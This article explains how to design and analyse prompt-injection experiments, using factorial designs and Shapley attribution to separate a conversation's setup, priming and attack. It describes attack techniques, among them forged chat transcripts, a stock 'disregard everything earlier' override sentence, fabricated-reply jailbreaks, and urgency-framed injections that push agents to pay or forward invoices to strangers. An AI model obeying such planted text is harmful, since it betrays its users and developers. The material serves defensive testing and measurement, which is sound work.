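# Separating the effects of setup, priming and attack in prompt-injection experiments

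## How setup, priming and attack come to share one conversation

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. The attacker puts an instruction that neither the software's owner nor its user gave into text the model will read. For example, an assistant summarising a customer's email may read a message telling it to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and may do so. Companies and researchers test for this weakness by attacking models and counting how often the attacks work. The results vary widely between models. On a tracker that the safety company Gray Swan launched in late 2026, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI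 Models*.

A percentage of this kind describes the outcome of whole conversations. Before the attack, the tester has usually told the model its role and which tools it has, and may also have exchanged friendly messages with it. These earlier parts could account for some, perhaps most, of the result. What the model receives as input helps explain why their effects are hard to separate.

### What the model receives

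A language model retains nothing of a conversation between replies, so the surrounding software sends it the earlier messages again with each new one. OpenAI describes each request to its models as "independent and stateless". It charges for the earlier messages each time they are sent to the model, even when its own servers store the conversation for the developer.

A model's context window is the text it can draw on while it composes a reply. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows*, this includes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), every message from the user, the model's own earlier replies, the descriptions of its tools, and whatever those tools have returned, such as a web page or a list of emails. The window has a limit, which is a million tokens (fragments of words) on the newest Claude models. Some software drops or summarises the oldest material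 in long conversations, so a tester cannot assume that the opening turns are still there, word for word, at the end.

Developers represent a conversation as a list of messages, each with the role of system, user or assistant (the model itself). Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that software turns this list into the single sequence of tokens that the model receives, adding control tokens to mark where each speaker starts and stops. In one of the guide's examples, the system message asks for a chatbot that talks like a pirate, the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting, and the model answers in pirate dialect that helicopters are not food. The system message is text earlier in the sequence, and training has made the model likely to continue in keeping with it, without any separate mechanism to enforce the dialect.

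Developers try to make models give some of that text priority. Willison (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, describes an OpenAI proposal to train models to consider whether an instruction from one level conflicts with the goals of a higher level. But this prioritization is learned in training, and it can fail. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, attributes many of the security problems in these systems to data and instructions reaching the model through the same channel. It compares this to SQL injection, an older attack in which a database executes commands typed into an ordinary form.

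This arrangement is useful to experimenters because anyone who controls the software can write the conversation history. OpenAI's guide shows a knock-knock joke with both speakers' lines written by hand and submitted as if the exchange had happened. A tester can use the same method to present a model with replies it never gave. These replies occupy the assistant's place in the sequence, surrounded by genuine control tokens. Someone typing into a chat box lacks this access but can still imitate a transcript inside a single user message.

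### Injection and jailbreaking

NIST distinguishes two kinds of prompt injection by who the attacker is. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the system's main user, who adds instructions to the more trusted ones from the developer. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in something the model will read later, such as a web page, shared document or email, and the user is often the victim. Indirect injection worries companies most when models act as agents, calling tools and taking actions on a person's behalf. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 indirect injection attacks on 13 leading models, with at least one success against each model.

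A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model past the restrictions on its own output, such as its refusal to explain how to make a weapon. People often use "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, which Willison (2024), the developer who named prompt injection, has complained about. In Willison's definitions, preserved in the blog note *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, injection depends on joining untrusted text to a trusted prompt, while jailbreaking attacks the safety filters in the model itself. The boundary remains contested. Willison faulted an earlier edition of NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* for classifying jailbreaks as direct injection. The 2025 edition calls a jailbreak a kind of "direct prompting attack", a broader category that also includes direct injection.

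In an experiment, jailbreaks and injections differ mainly in what counts as success. A jailbreak succeeds when the model produces content that its developers trained it to refuse. An injection succeeds when the model obeys text that had no authority to instruct it, even if the act is harmless, like adding an appointment to a calendar. One message can do both, and the tester then has to decide which to score.

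### Three stages and their borders

The parts of a test conversation are called setup, priming and attack. Setup is everything that defines the situation before the test: the system prompt, role, tools, task and rules. Priming is earlier turns or content that may change how the model treats later content, without containing the attack instruction. The attack, or injection, is the text containing the instruction that the tester wants the model to follow even though it shouldn't.

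The tester decides where setup, priming and attack begin and end, because nothing in the token sequence marks the boundaries. Some lines could fall on either side of a boundary, most obviously those that assign the model a role. NIST's taxonomy gives "You are a helpful financial assistant" as the opening of an ordinary system prompt, and later lists role-play, in which an attacker steers the model into a persona, as a jailbreaking technique. Suppose a tester tells a model that it is an easy-going game host. The line is setup if it sits in the system prompt of every run and the tester has no interest in its effect, but priming if it comes in an early user message and the tester wants to know whether it makes the model more susceptible to the attack. Either label is defensible as long as the tester records it before the first run, since choosing it afterwards would let the tester credit the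 result to whichever stage makes the better story.

Gradual attacks raise the same problem on a larger scale. NIST describes one called Crescendo, which uses a series of seemingly harmless prompts to lead a model to produce what it would normally refuse. One tester might reasonably call the whole series the attack, while another might call the early prompts priming and only the final request the attack. They would then report identical conversations differently.

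### A number-guessing game

Thomas (2025) describes a harmless injection in the post *Why smart instruction-following makes prompt injection easier*. In March 2023, Thomas asked ChatGPT to think of a number between one and five, which Thomas would try to guess. ChatGPT agreed and said it had a number in mind. Thomas then sent a single message formatted as a chat log. It contained a guess, a made-up reply from ChatGPT rejecting it, a second guess, and a made-up reply conceding that the second guess was right. The message ended by asking whether the user had won. ChatGPT 3.5 and 4, the current versions at the time, both said yes. The same text still worked when Thomas tried it on ChatGPT-5 and Claude on 12 November 2025.

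In Thomas's version only one real exchange, the agreement to play, comes before the forgery. A tester could extend it into all three stages. The system prompt makes the model a game host and states the rules (setup). The user and the model play several real rounds, all of them good-humoured (priming). Then comes the message with the forged transcript (attack), and the run counts as a success if the model tells the user that the user has won. Suppose it does. Several explanations fit:

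- The forged text did the work, because the model treated the imitation lines as real earlier turns. Thomas favours this account: a capable model generalises from the chat format of its training to anything that resembles it. Researchers call such mistakes about who wrote a piece of text role confusion.
- The rules did the work. With only five numbers to choose from, a player soon wins, and announcing a win is part of a host's job. Nothing in the rules told the model to check a claim of victory.
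- The cooperative rounds did the work. After several turns of agreeable play the model went on being agreeable, an example of what experimenters call carryover, and it might have accepted a much cruder claim.
- The model would have conceded anyway. Had the user simply asserted that five was correct, with no warm-up and no transcript, the answer might have been the same.
- The model had no number to defend. On older Claude models, Anthropic notes, the service strips the model's private reasoning from earlier turns, so a number that the model had chosen only there would be gone by the next message. Newer models keep that reasoning by default. A tester might never think of this as part of the setup, yet it decides whether the model could have contradicted the forgery at all.

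More than one of these may be true at once. For example, the forgery might work only after friendly rounds, or only when the number has disappeared. The model may also have recognised that the user wrote the transcript and accepted its premises when answering the question, in which case it agreed without mistaking anyone's identity.

Thomas reports trying the same trick to get terrible legal advice when ChatGPT 3.5 was current, but the model's safety training soon stopped it. A forged transcript therefore does not always work. However, both the request and its stakes differed from those in the guessing game, so the comparison cannot show how much of the agreement in the game came from the forgery and how much from the prize being trivial.

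### Counting successes

One reply shows that an outcome is possible. To learn how common it is, testers repeat the conversation, or run many different ones, and compute the attack success rate (ASR), the share of runs in which the model follows the attack's instructions, as judged by a rule the testers set in advance. If the model declares the user the winner in 70 of 100 guessing games, the rate is 70%.

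The rule for counting an attack as successful deserves as much care as the attack. *Render Before Reading* (2026), which studies a defence against injection, uses a strict rule that requires the agent to complete the attacker's goal with the right details, and a relaxed one that also counts botched attempts at the harmful action. The success rate also depends on which runs are included. If 40 of 100 runs end in garbled output and 12 of the remaining 60 succeed, the rate is 12% over all runs and 20% over the valid ones. The number of attempts also affects the rate. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 controlled a computer screen without added safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, rising to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed.

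Two public test beds recur throughout this literature. One is *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates office, workplace-chat, travel and banking environments. An agent carries out a user's task with real tool calls while the data contains an injection, and fixed checks on the state of the environment determine whether the attacker's goal was met. The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 security cases. It has since grown to over 900 pairings of user and attacker tasks, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

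*INJECAGENT* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) is more scripted. Its 1,054 test cases combine 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions. Each case assumes that the agent has already called the right tool and received a result containing the attacker's instruction, and the test measures what the agent does next.

One comparison in InjecAgent isolates part of a conversation fairly well. Zhan and colleagues ran every case twice. In the second run, they put a stock sentence telling the model to disregard everything earlier in front of the attacker's instruction, and kept the setup and history the same. For GPT-4, the success rate among valid outputs rose from 23.6% to 47.0%, probably because of the extra sentence. For Claude-2, it fell from 11.4% to 3.4%, so even a cleanly isolated effect may apply to only one model.

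Most published rates offer no such comparison, and seemingly minor parts of the setup can change them substantially. Under AgentDojo's default system prompt, the experiments in *Render Before Reading* recorded no successful attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5. In the logs, the agent had often put off financial actions because the request lacked detail, which is different from resisting the attacker. The experiments therefore used a system prompt telling the agent it had enough information to act. *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates new attacks for the same environments, found a related pattern in how much the user's request left open. Among banking tasks, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left most decisions to the agent, 23.2% in the middle group and 13.9% when the user specified the task fully. However, each group contains different tasks, which may also differ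 in other ways.

Priming is even harder to find in such figures, because a case in either test bed starts with the user's request and has no friendly rounds before it. If a tester adds friendly rounds to the guessing game, runs it 100 times and counts 70 concessions, the 70% success rate applies to the combination of the role, the rules, the friendly rounds and the forged transcript. It doesn't show which stage produced the success.

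## Choosing the effect to measure and crossing the stages

The 70% success rate in the guessing game is for all three stages combined. Some testers never need to know how much the role, the friendly rounds or the forged transcript contributed. Testers who do want to know this have to run more conversations and decide what "contributed" means.

### When a total is enough

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that reads and sends email. The developer writes the system prompt, and the employee holds the conversation. An outsider who wants an invoice sent to the wrong address can only plant text in a message that the assistant will read. A threat model describes who the attacker is and what the attacker controls, which here is only the attack. The company wants to know how often planted text works in its employees' real conversations, whatever setup and priming those contain. If it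 is only deciding whether to launch the assistant or which defence to buy, it does not need to know how much each stage contributed to the result.

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) classifies injections by their properties and builds test cases from the classification. On these cases, attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time with no defence and 7.5% of the time with either DeBERTa or PromptArmor, but the agent's score for useful task completion was 90% with PromptArmor and 40% with DeBERTa. A third defence, CaMeL, cut attack success to 2.5% but had a task completion score of only 27.5%. A company buying a defence can choose among these from the totals alone, without knowing why any of the attacks worked.

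However, a total depends on the threat model. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven models as web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks. Injections sent as fixed text succeeded on between 0.49% and 4.00% of tasks, depending on the model. When the attacker could revise the injection and try up to 64 times, the range rose to 30.66% to 95.41%, and the models ranked differently. GPT-5.5 had the lowest success rate for fixed text, at 0.49%, compared with 2.05% for Sonnet 5. Against the adaptive attacker, Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate, at 30.66%, compared with 65.23% for GPT-5.5. A company that expects persistent attackers but tests with fixed text could therefore choose a less resistant model.

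Attribution is useful when someone can change one stage and leave the others alone. The developer can tighten the system prompt, and the company can remove the priming by making the assistant open a fresh conversation for every email. Both would like to know how much a change would help before making it. If the attacker is a dishonest employee who can chat with the assistant for as long as they like before attacking, they control both the priming and the attack, so the effect to measure is the joint effect of those two stages under the developer's setup.

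### Eight versions of one conversation

Let Y(s, p, a) be the success rate for a given combination of setup, priming and attack. Each letter is 1 if the stage under study is present and 0 if something neutral replaces it. Every conversation has some setup, so s = 0 means an ordinary reference prompt. For a = 0, the best replacement is often a sham injection, which is harmless text in the same position and form as the attack.

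An experiment that runs every combination of stage versions has a factorial design, and each combination is a cell. Three stages with two versions each make eight cells. Social scientists use the same design on people. *Analysis and sample-size determination for $2^K$ audit experiments with binary response* (2025) applies it to 96 lawyers in a study of racial discrimination in access to justice. Each lawyer has eight potential outcomes, one for each version of the approach they might receive. A lawyer who has answered one version can't respond to the next as if it were the first, but a model that retains nothing between conversations can. A tester can therefore run the same task in all eight cells, so that differences between tasks aren't mistaken for differences between cells.

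The following numbers are invented. The setup under study is a system prompt that tells the email assistant to act without asking for confirmation. The priming is a series of earlier turns in which the employee has the assistant forward invoices to outside accountants. The attack is a planted request to send the latest invoice to a stranger. A run counts as a success if the assistant sends that invoice to any outside address the employee did not name.

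| Context (invented figures) | Without the attack | With the attack | Effect of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, no priming | Y(0,0,0) = 0% | Y(0,0,1) = 8% | 8 points |
| Permissive prompt, no priming | Y(1,0,0) = 1% | Y(1,0,1) = 12% | 11 points |
| Ordinary prompt, priming | Y(0,1,0) = 2% | Y(0,1,1) = 30% | 28 points |
| Permissive prompt, priming | Y(1,1,0) = 10% | Y(1,1,1) = 62% | 52 points |

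The effect of the attack in a given context is Y(s,p,1) − Y(s,p,0). Here it ranges from 8 to 52 points, so "the effect of the attack" is undefined until the tester specifies a context or a way of averaging over contexts. The average is 24.75 points if all contexts are weighted equally.

Equal weights suit a tester who has no reason to prefer one context, but a company usually has a reason. If its assistant always runs with the permissive prompt and one conversation in ten contains the earlier forwarding, the average effect its employees face is 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 52, or 15.1 points. Zhao and Ding (2021), in *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments*, recommend the same reasoning for a pilot study. If a third of the eventual population will receive a second treatment, the average should give that context a weight of one third, however many people received it in the pilot.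 More generally, they hold that the quantity to estimate depends on the question.

Published averages also depend on weights, even if nobody chose those weights carefully. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), a study of injections into documents that models turn into compliance paperwork, crossed industrial tasks with types of attack and recorded a 65.1% success rate over 3,000 trials. Attacks that aimed to falsify the output succeeded 74% of the time in procurement and 97% in predictive maintenance. A manufacturer that uses a model for only one of these jobs should use the success rate for that job, because the 65.1% reflects the experiment's mix of tasks and attacks.

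An interaction is how much one stage's effect depends on another stage. Under the ordinary prompt, priming raises the attack's effect from 8 points to 28, so the two-way interaction of priming and attack is 20 points. Under the permissive prompt, priming raises it from 11 to 52, an interaction of 41 points. The three-way interaction is the difference between these two interactions, 21 points. It is the same whichever pair the tester starts with. The interaction of setup and attack, for example, is 3 points without priming and 24 with it, which also differ by 21. Permission to act without asking roughly doubles the amount by which a history of forwarding invoices increases the attack's effect.

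Testers who use regression software should check how it codes the stages. If the code is 0 for absent and 1 for present, and the model includes all the interactions, the coefficient for the attack is its effect with every other stage absent, which is 8 points. If the code is −1 and +1, twice the coefficient is the equally weighted average effect, 24.75 points. Zhao and Ding show that both estimates are sound but measure different effects. With the −1 and +1 coding, doubling the coefficient for a pair of stages gives only half of their average interaction as defined here.

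### Success without an attack

The runs behind Y(1,1,0) included no attack, but in 10% of them the assistant sent an invoice somewhere the employee had not asked it to go. It had permission to act and had recently forwarded other invoices. This may be a serious fault in the product, but it is not evidence of susceptibility to injection. Adding the attack in the same context raised the rate by 52 points, to 62%, so attributing the full 62% to the attack would overstate its effect.

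A figure like this can also mean that the scoring rule is too loose. The rule in this invented example counts any outside address that the employee did not name. If it counted only the stranger's address, which the assistant could learn only from the planted text, the cell would be close to zero. The earlier turns may also contain something close to the attack instruction, in which case the tester has mislabelled part of the attack as priming.

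*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports results without an attack alongside the results for each attack. The benchmark hides injections in long documents, such as papers for review and proposed changes to software. Without any injection, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct approved 13% of the code changes, the outcome the attacker wanted. Some changes may deserve approval, or the model may approve changes too readily. A plain injected instruction raised the rate to 34%, so its effect was 21 percentage points. In the paper-review task, the same model gave a top rating to 3% of papers without an attack and 100% with one, so the effect was 97 points, close to the success rate.

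### Dividing the credit

People often want one number per stage even after seeing all eight cells. Climate scientists face the same demand when they change carbon dioxide, ice sheets and vegetation in a simulation and ask how much of the warming each caused. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (Jansma, 2026) distinguishes decomposition, which finds every separate effect and every interaction, from attribution, which assigns a single value to each factor.

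In the invented table, Y(0,0,0) is zero. Setup alone adds 1 point, priming alone 2 and the attack alone 8. Setup and priming together reach 10%, which is 7 points more than the sum of their separate effects. The corresponding excess is 3 points for setup and attack, and 20 for priming and attack. All these effects add up to 41 points, but the full conversation reaches 62%, so the remaining 21 points appear only when all three stages are present. The separate effects make up 11 of the 62 points, or 18%. Jansma's own example, a climate simulation with 14 factors, was much closer to additive, with separate effects making up 77% of the total response.

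The usual method of attribution is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. It divides every interaction equally among the stages that produce it:

- Setup: 1 + 7/2 + 3/2 + 21/3 = 13.0 points
- Priming: 2 + 7/2 + 20/2 + 21/3 = 22.5 points
- Attack: 8 + 3/2 + 20/2 + 21/3 = 26.5 points

A tester can get the same shares by adding the stages one at a time in each of the six possible orders and averaging what each stage adds. The attack adds 52 points in the two orders where it comes last, 8 in the two where it comes first, 11 when it follows only the setup and 28 when it follows only the priming. The average over the six orders is 26.5 points. Jansma shows that the two calculations agree for any number of factors.

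The Shapley rule is the only one whose shares have all four of the following properties. The shares add up exactly to the total, a stage that never changes anything receives zero, two stages that always have the same effect receive the same share, and the shares stay consistent when a tester adds or rescales outcomes. That makes it the right rule only for someone who wants all four. Dividing the 21 points that need all three stages equally among them is a convention, because the eight cells give no basis for crediting those points to any particular stage.

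How the 62-point total is divided among the stages depends on the order in which they are added. Adding them in conversation order attributes 1 point to setup, 9 to priming and 52 to the attack. Adding them in reverse attributes 32 to setup, 22 to priming and 8 to the attack. The order of the conversation doesn't show which split is right, because all three stages are in the model's context when it writes the final reply.

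Shapley shares also hide how the stages combine, a criticism that *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (2025) makes in general terms. Suppose there are only two stages, priming and attack, and together they produce 60% success. Each might add 30 points independently, they might produce success only in combination, or either might produce the full 60% alone. Each stage's share is 30 points in all three cases. However, removing the priming would reduce success by 30 points in the first case, by 60 in the second, and not at all in the third.

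For a practical decision, the difference between two cells is usually better than a share. A developer considering replacing the permissive prompt should expect success to fall from 62% to 30% in conversations that contain both priming and an attack. The setup's Shapley share of 13 points would greatly understate this 32-point drop. If a report prints all eight rates, readers can calculate whichever of these quantities they need.

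### Changing one factor at a time

Many testers would skip half the cells and change one thing at a time. In *Do Interactions Matter?*, Box (1989) observed that engineers commonly learn to experiment this way and that the method ignores interactions.

The error from testing one stage at a time depends on the starting point. A tester who begins with the neutral conversation and adds one stage at a time sees effects of 1, 2 and 8 points. Adding these up would predict a success rate of 11% for the full conversation, but the true rate is 62%. A tester who begins with the full conversation and removes one stage at a time sees falls of 32, 50 and 52 points, which add up to 134 points, more than twice the true rate. Both testers measured correctly, but each measured every stage in only one context, so neither can tell that the context matters.

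*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes the same problem in tracing an agent's failure to a particular step. If an agent fails only when two steps both go wrong, each step appears fully responsible while the other stays bad, so the two effects add up to about 2 failures for every one that happened. If the other step usually goes right, both effects are close to zero. Shapley values assign each step half of the combined effect. On a simulated agent whose true combined effect was 0.91, Shah's Shapley estimates for the two steps were 0.44 and 0.45.

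Papers on attacks often use the removal version and call it an ablation study. *Response Attack* (2025) describes a jailbreak that primes the model with a fabricated harmful reply. On Gemini 2.5, success fell from 83.5% to 52.5% without that reply and the prompt that followed it, so the 31-point drop is the effect of removing both. A separate ablation left out the rewording of the original request. Success fell less, and *Response Attack* concludes that the fabricated context is the main driver. This comparison ranks two removals from the full attack. To learn whether the fabricated reply works better on a reworded request, a tester would also need the success rate with neither the reply nor the rewording.

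Although the factorial design has eight cells, it uses runs efficiently because every run helps to estimate every stage's average effect. With 800 runs, varying one factor at a time gives four cells of 200, and each effect compares 200 runs with 200. The factorial design gives eight cells of 100. The attack is present in four of them and absent in the other four, so its average effect compares 400 runs with 400. Estimating interactions precisely takes more runs than estimating average effects precisely, but the one-factor-at-a-time design cannot estimate interactions with any number of runs because it lacks the necessary cells.

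### ContextLure: a factorial inside the attack

*ContextLure* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who can read a user's harmless conversation with an agent but cannot alter it. The attacker later gets one chance to plant a message in a web page, an email or a tool result. For example, the conversation may mention a failed transfer, and the planted message may present a payment to the attacker as the way to complete it. The request may be more persuasive because the transfer really did fail, but that failure doesn't authorize a payment to a stranger.

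The researchers fixed each conversation before generating the attack. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote five-message conversations based on existing collections of customer-service and other task dialogues, choosing cases where the user's task remained unresolved. It received the user's goal but neither the attacker's goal nor the attack. An automated attacker then read the fixed conversation, picked out one piece of evidence, such as a deadline or a failed attempt, and wrote a single injection. The tests ran in AgentDojo and InjecAgent, and the victim model's replies could not influence the wording of an attack.

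Against Qwen3.5-27B in AgentDojo, the benchmark's standard attack succeeded 20.3% of the time and ContextLure 33.8%. In InjecAgent, the rates were 40.8% and 87.3%. The abstract gives ContextLure's success rate in AgentDojo as 67.4%, but in the results table that figure is the share of users' tasks the agent completed while under attack.

To find out what made the difference, Han and colleagues crossed two features of the attack. One was evidence taken from the conversation. The other was rewriting, which presents the malicious action as urgent or important. Without a defence, the four cells were:

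- Neither (the default attack): 24.6%
- Evidence only: 29.5%
- Rewriting only: 38.0%
- Both: 44.6%

Evidence adds 4.9 points to the default attack and 6.6 points to a rewritten one. The interaction is the difference between these effects, 1.7 points (44.6 − 29.5 − 38.0 + 24.6). Rewriting adds 13.4 points without evidence and 15.1 with it. At face value, the two features work almost independently, and rewriting matters more. Because the interaction is so small, there is little to dispute in the Shapley shares, which are 5.8 points for evidence and 14.3 for rewriting after rounding.

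The 1.7 points could easily be noise, because the results for the four cells come without the number of runs or any measure of uncertainty. The victim model is not named either. The agent completed only 14% to 26% of users' tasks in these cells, far below the 67.4% for Qwen3.5-27B under the full attack. The model or the protocol was evidently different, so the four cells cannot directly explain the rise from 20.3% to 33.8%.

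The experiment repeated the four cells under each of five defences. A defence is part of the setup, so these results show whether the interaction depends on the setup. The last column below can be calculated from the other four.

| Defence | Neither | Evidence only | Rewriting only | Both | Interaction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 29.5% | 38.0% | 44.6% | +1.7 |
| Injection detector | 1.9% | 2.1% | 4.6% | 6.2% | +1.4 |
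| Lakera Guard (a commercial filter) | 3.1% | 8.0% | 18.9% | 16.5% | −7.3 |
| Instructions to resist injection | 5.8% | 13.9% | 12.8% | 19.4% | −1.5 |
| Markers around untrusted data | 5.2% | 11.6% | 22.1% | 27.6% | −0.9 |
| Repetition of the user's request | 2.3% | 13.3% | 23.6% | 21.6% | −13.0 |

Adding evidence to a rewritten attack made it slightly less successful in two setups, one with Lakera Guard and one where the software repeated the user's request. The same evidence raised the default attack's success rate in those setups by 4.9 and 11.0 points. If these differences are real, a statement such as "evidence from the conversation strengthens injections" holds only for some setups. The missing run counts also limit this comparison.

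The interaction was far stronger in a separate experiment that varied which evidence the attacker chose, rather than whether there was any. On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with evidence about events in the task, low-pressure attacks succeeded 16.8% of the time, and the same attacks rewritten to press for quick action succeeded 84.0% of the time. The corresponding rates were 16.8% and 42.4% with evidence chosen at random, and 24.4% and 37.5% with evidence about events concerning the user. Urgency therefore raised the success rate by 67.2 points with task evidence and 25.6 points with random evidence, an interaction of 41.6 points.

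The size of this interaction depends on the wording and the model. Rewriting that presented the action as important, without pressing for speed, added 25.6 points with task evidence and 10.8 with random evidence, an interaction of 14.8 points. Rewriting that said the agent had to avert or repair a serious consequence added between 25.6 and 26.0 points whatever the evidence. Even urgent wording produced little of the interaction in another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where it added 28.4 points with task evidence and 19.0 with random evidence. A tester who had tried only DeepSeek, or only the wording about consequences, would have reported that the choice of evidence and the rewriting barely interact.

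Han and colleagues note that their reference condition, the low-pressure attack, changes from one figure to another. In the figure that shows gains from rewriting, this attack had no access to the conversation, so the gains combine the effects of evidence and rewriting. In the figure that compares categories of evidence, it already includes the evidence, so the gains come from rewriting alone. The bars in the two figures therefore measure different effects. Han and colleagues also write that their factorial cannot fully separate "envelope, discourse, and semantic framing" (roughly, the message's outer form, its rhetoric and what it claims), since rewriting an attack to sound urgent tends to change all three at once. They add that different parts of the study used different sets of cases and model versions, and that some rates leave out runs that ended in unresolved errors.

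Han and colleagues do not state whether the victim model had the harmless conversation in its context in every cell. Both features in the factorial describe the attack's text, not whether the conversation was present. If the conversation was in context in all four cells, priming was constant, and the comparison isolates the attack's wording but does not estimate the effect of priming. If it was in context only in the cells with evidence, the 4.9 and 6.6 points combine the effect of citing the conversation with the effect of having it in context. If it was never in context, the evidence worked without any earlier turns to support it. Testing the default and evidence-based attacks, each with and without the conversation in the victim's context, would separate the effect of the attack's wording from the effect of priming.

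### When there are too many cells

Each additional factor doubles the number of cells. If a tester splits the setup into role, tools and rules, and the priming into friendly tone and earlier forwarding, those five factors and the attack produce 64 cells. A fractional factorial design runs only some of these cells, and the choice of cells determines which effects the tester can no longer tell apart.

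Running only half the cells is a poor choice when there are just three stages. NIST's *Process Improvement*, a chapter of its engineering statistics handbook, describes the half fraction of a 2×2×2 design, which has four cells. One half of the invented table consists of the three conversations with a single stage and the conversation with all three. From these, the setup's average effect appears to be (1 + 62)/2 − (2 + 8)/2, or 26.5 points. The other half consists of the neutral conversation and the three with exactly two stages, and the same calculation gives (10 + 12)/2 − (0 + 30)/2, or −4. All eight cells give 11.25. The two halves disagree because four cells cannot separate the setup's own effect from the interaction between priming and attack, which the first half adds to the setup's effect and the second subtracts from it.

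In the NIST handbook's practice data, one factor's effect is 8.5 when calculated from all eight runs and 8 when calculated from half of them (a half fraction). The next factor's effect is 1.5 from all eight runs but 16 from the half fraction. The handbook recommends the half fraction only to experimenters who are confident that interactions are small. A prompt-injection tester who suspects that priming helps the attack is assuming a sizeable interaction, and should run all eight cells.

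Running only half the combinations is safer with five factors. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) tested five changes to the design and training of a small language model in 16 of the 32 possible combinations. It ran every combination with an odd number of changes (five with one change, ten with three, and one with all five). In this half, each average effect overlaps only with the interaction of the other four factors, and each two-way interaction overlaps only with the interaction of the other three.

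Sengupta's results also show how changing one factor at a time can mislead. Adding a gate to the model's attention layers reduced prediction error by 0.019 when it was the only change to the basic model. Averaged over the 16 combinations, the gate raised the error by 0.0018, which was within the range of noise. Someone who tested the gate only on the basic model would have kept it, even though its benefit mostly disappeared when it was combined with other changes.

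Sengupta ran every combination twice, but warns that repetition measures noise and does not separate the overlapping effects. The overlap matters more for injection experiments than for Sengupta's. In the invented table, the three-way interaction is 21 points, larger than the setup's average effect. In the 16-cell design, an interaction of that size would look like an interaction between the other two factors. A tester who finds a surprising two-way interaction should run some of the omitted cells before explaining it.

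For still longer lists, testers can screen the components first. *TCARD* (2026) started with 15 optional components of a prompt, such as a role or a worked example, and required every prompt to contain exactly three. That leaves 455 possible prompts, and each design ran 21 of them on the same 200 mathematics problems. Twenty-one results are too few to estimate the 105 two-way interactions among 15 components, so this screening can only suggest which components deserve attention. It can also miss a component that works only in combination with another. Friendly turns, for example, might have no effect unless an attack follows them. Testers screening for priming should therefore include the attack in some of the runs, then cross the few components that stand out with the attack in a full factorial.

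## How earlier turns distort a later measurement

Comparing cells works only if each run starts in exactly the state its cell describes. Suppose a tester saves time by trying a dozen attacks on the email assistant in one long chat, and the assistant refuses the first four. The fourth attack may be weak, or the three earlier refusals may have made another one more likely. This carryover works like priming, but the design doesn't account for it.

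### Carryover from the model's own replies

*Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly models repeat their own earlier behaviour. Three open models answered series of questions in simulated conversations of 20 alternating turns, with 100 conversations for each model and set of questions. The researchers labelled every answer for one behaviour: refusal, hallucination (a false or nonsensical answer) or sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts).

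They treated each conversation as a two-state Markov chain, a process in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. For refusals, the two states are "refused" and "answered". Counting how often each state follows itself or the other gives a 2×2 table of probabilities, called the transition matrix. Its trace is the probability that a refusal follows a refusal plus the probability that an answer follows an answer.

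Without carryover, the model refuses with the same probability p whatever it did before. A refusal then follows a refusal with probability p, and an answer follows an answer with probability 1 − p, so the trace, which is the sum of these two probabilities, is 1 for any p. When the trace is above 1, the excess equals the chance of a refusal after a refusal minus the chance of a refusal after an answer.

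The mean trace over six sets of questions was 1.31. Refusals had the highest values, 1.57 and 1.59 on two collections of risky requests. On the first, models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and about 33% after an answer, a gap of 57 points. In a chain of this kind, the gap is multiplied by 0.57 at each further turn, so it falls to about 32 points after two turns and 19 after three. Simhi and colleagues also found that behaviour two or three turns back had a small influence of its own, so the simple chain may understate how long the effect lasts.

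A high rate of repetition does not by itself show carryover. On one set of factual questions, models hallucinated 74% of the time after a previous hallucination, which Simhi and colleagues count as a strong effect. But the models also hallucinated 62% of the time after a correct answer. Most of the repetition came from questions the models often got wrong anyway.

The refusal figures have a similar weakness. The researchers put similar questions next to each other, and a model may refuse two similar requests because both are dangerous. When they shuffled the topics, the persistence became much weaker. They take this to mean that carryover needs a coherent conversation, but we would also expect this result if the similarity of neighbouring questions had produced much of the effect.

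A further test held the question fixed and varied what the model had done just before it. The resulting traces were only 1.17 and 1.05 for refusals, 1.20 and 1.13 for sycophancy, and 1.03 for both sets of factual questions. The comparison with the earlier figures is rough, because this test used one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and only questions that had drawn both kinds of behaviour. Still, the 17-point carryover implied by the refusal trace of 1.17 would be larger than the effect of rewriting the default attack in ContextLure's factorial.

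None of these behaviours is obedience to an injection, so testers need to look for carryover in their own logs. It appears as streaks, in which success is more likely after a success than after a failure. Making that comparison separately for each attack avoids the problem of similar neighbours.

### Two orders, four numbers

A trial's place in the conversation can also affect its result. Later trials have more text before them, and if a tester always begins with the mildest attack, the harsher ones always come after it. Researchers usually deal with this by varying the order. In the simplest version, the AB/BA crossover design, half the participants receive treatment A and then B, and the other half receive B and then A, so each participant serves as their own comparison. According to *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis*, a crossover trial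 can in theory be as precise as a trial with separate groups while using half as many people.

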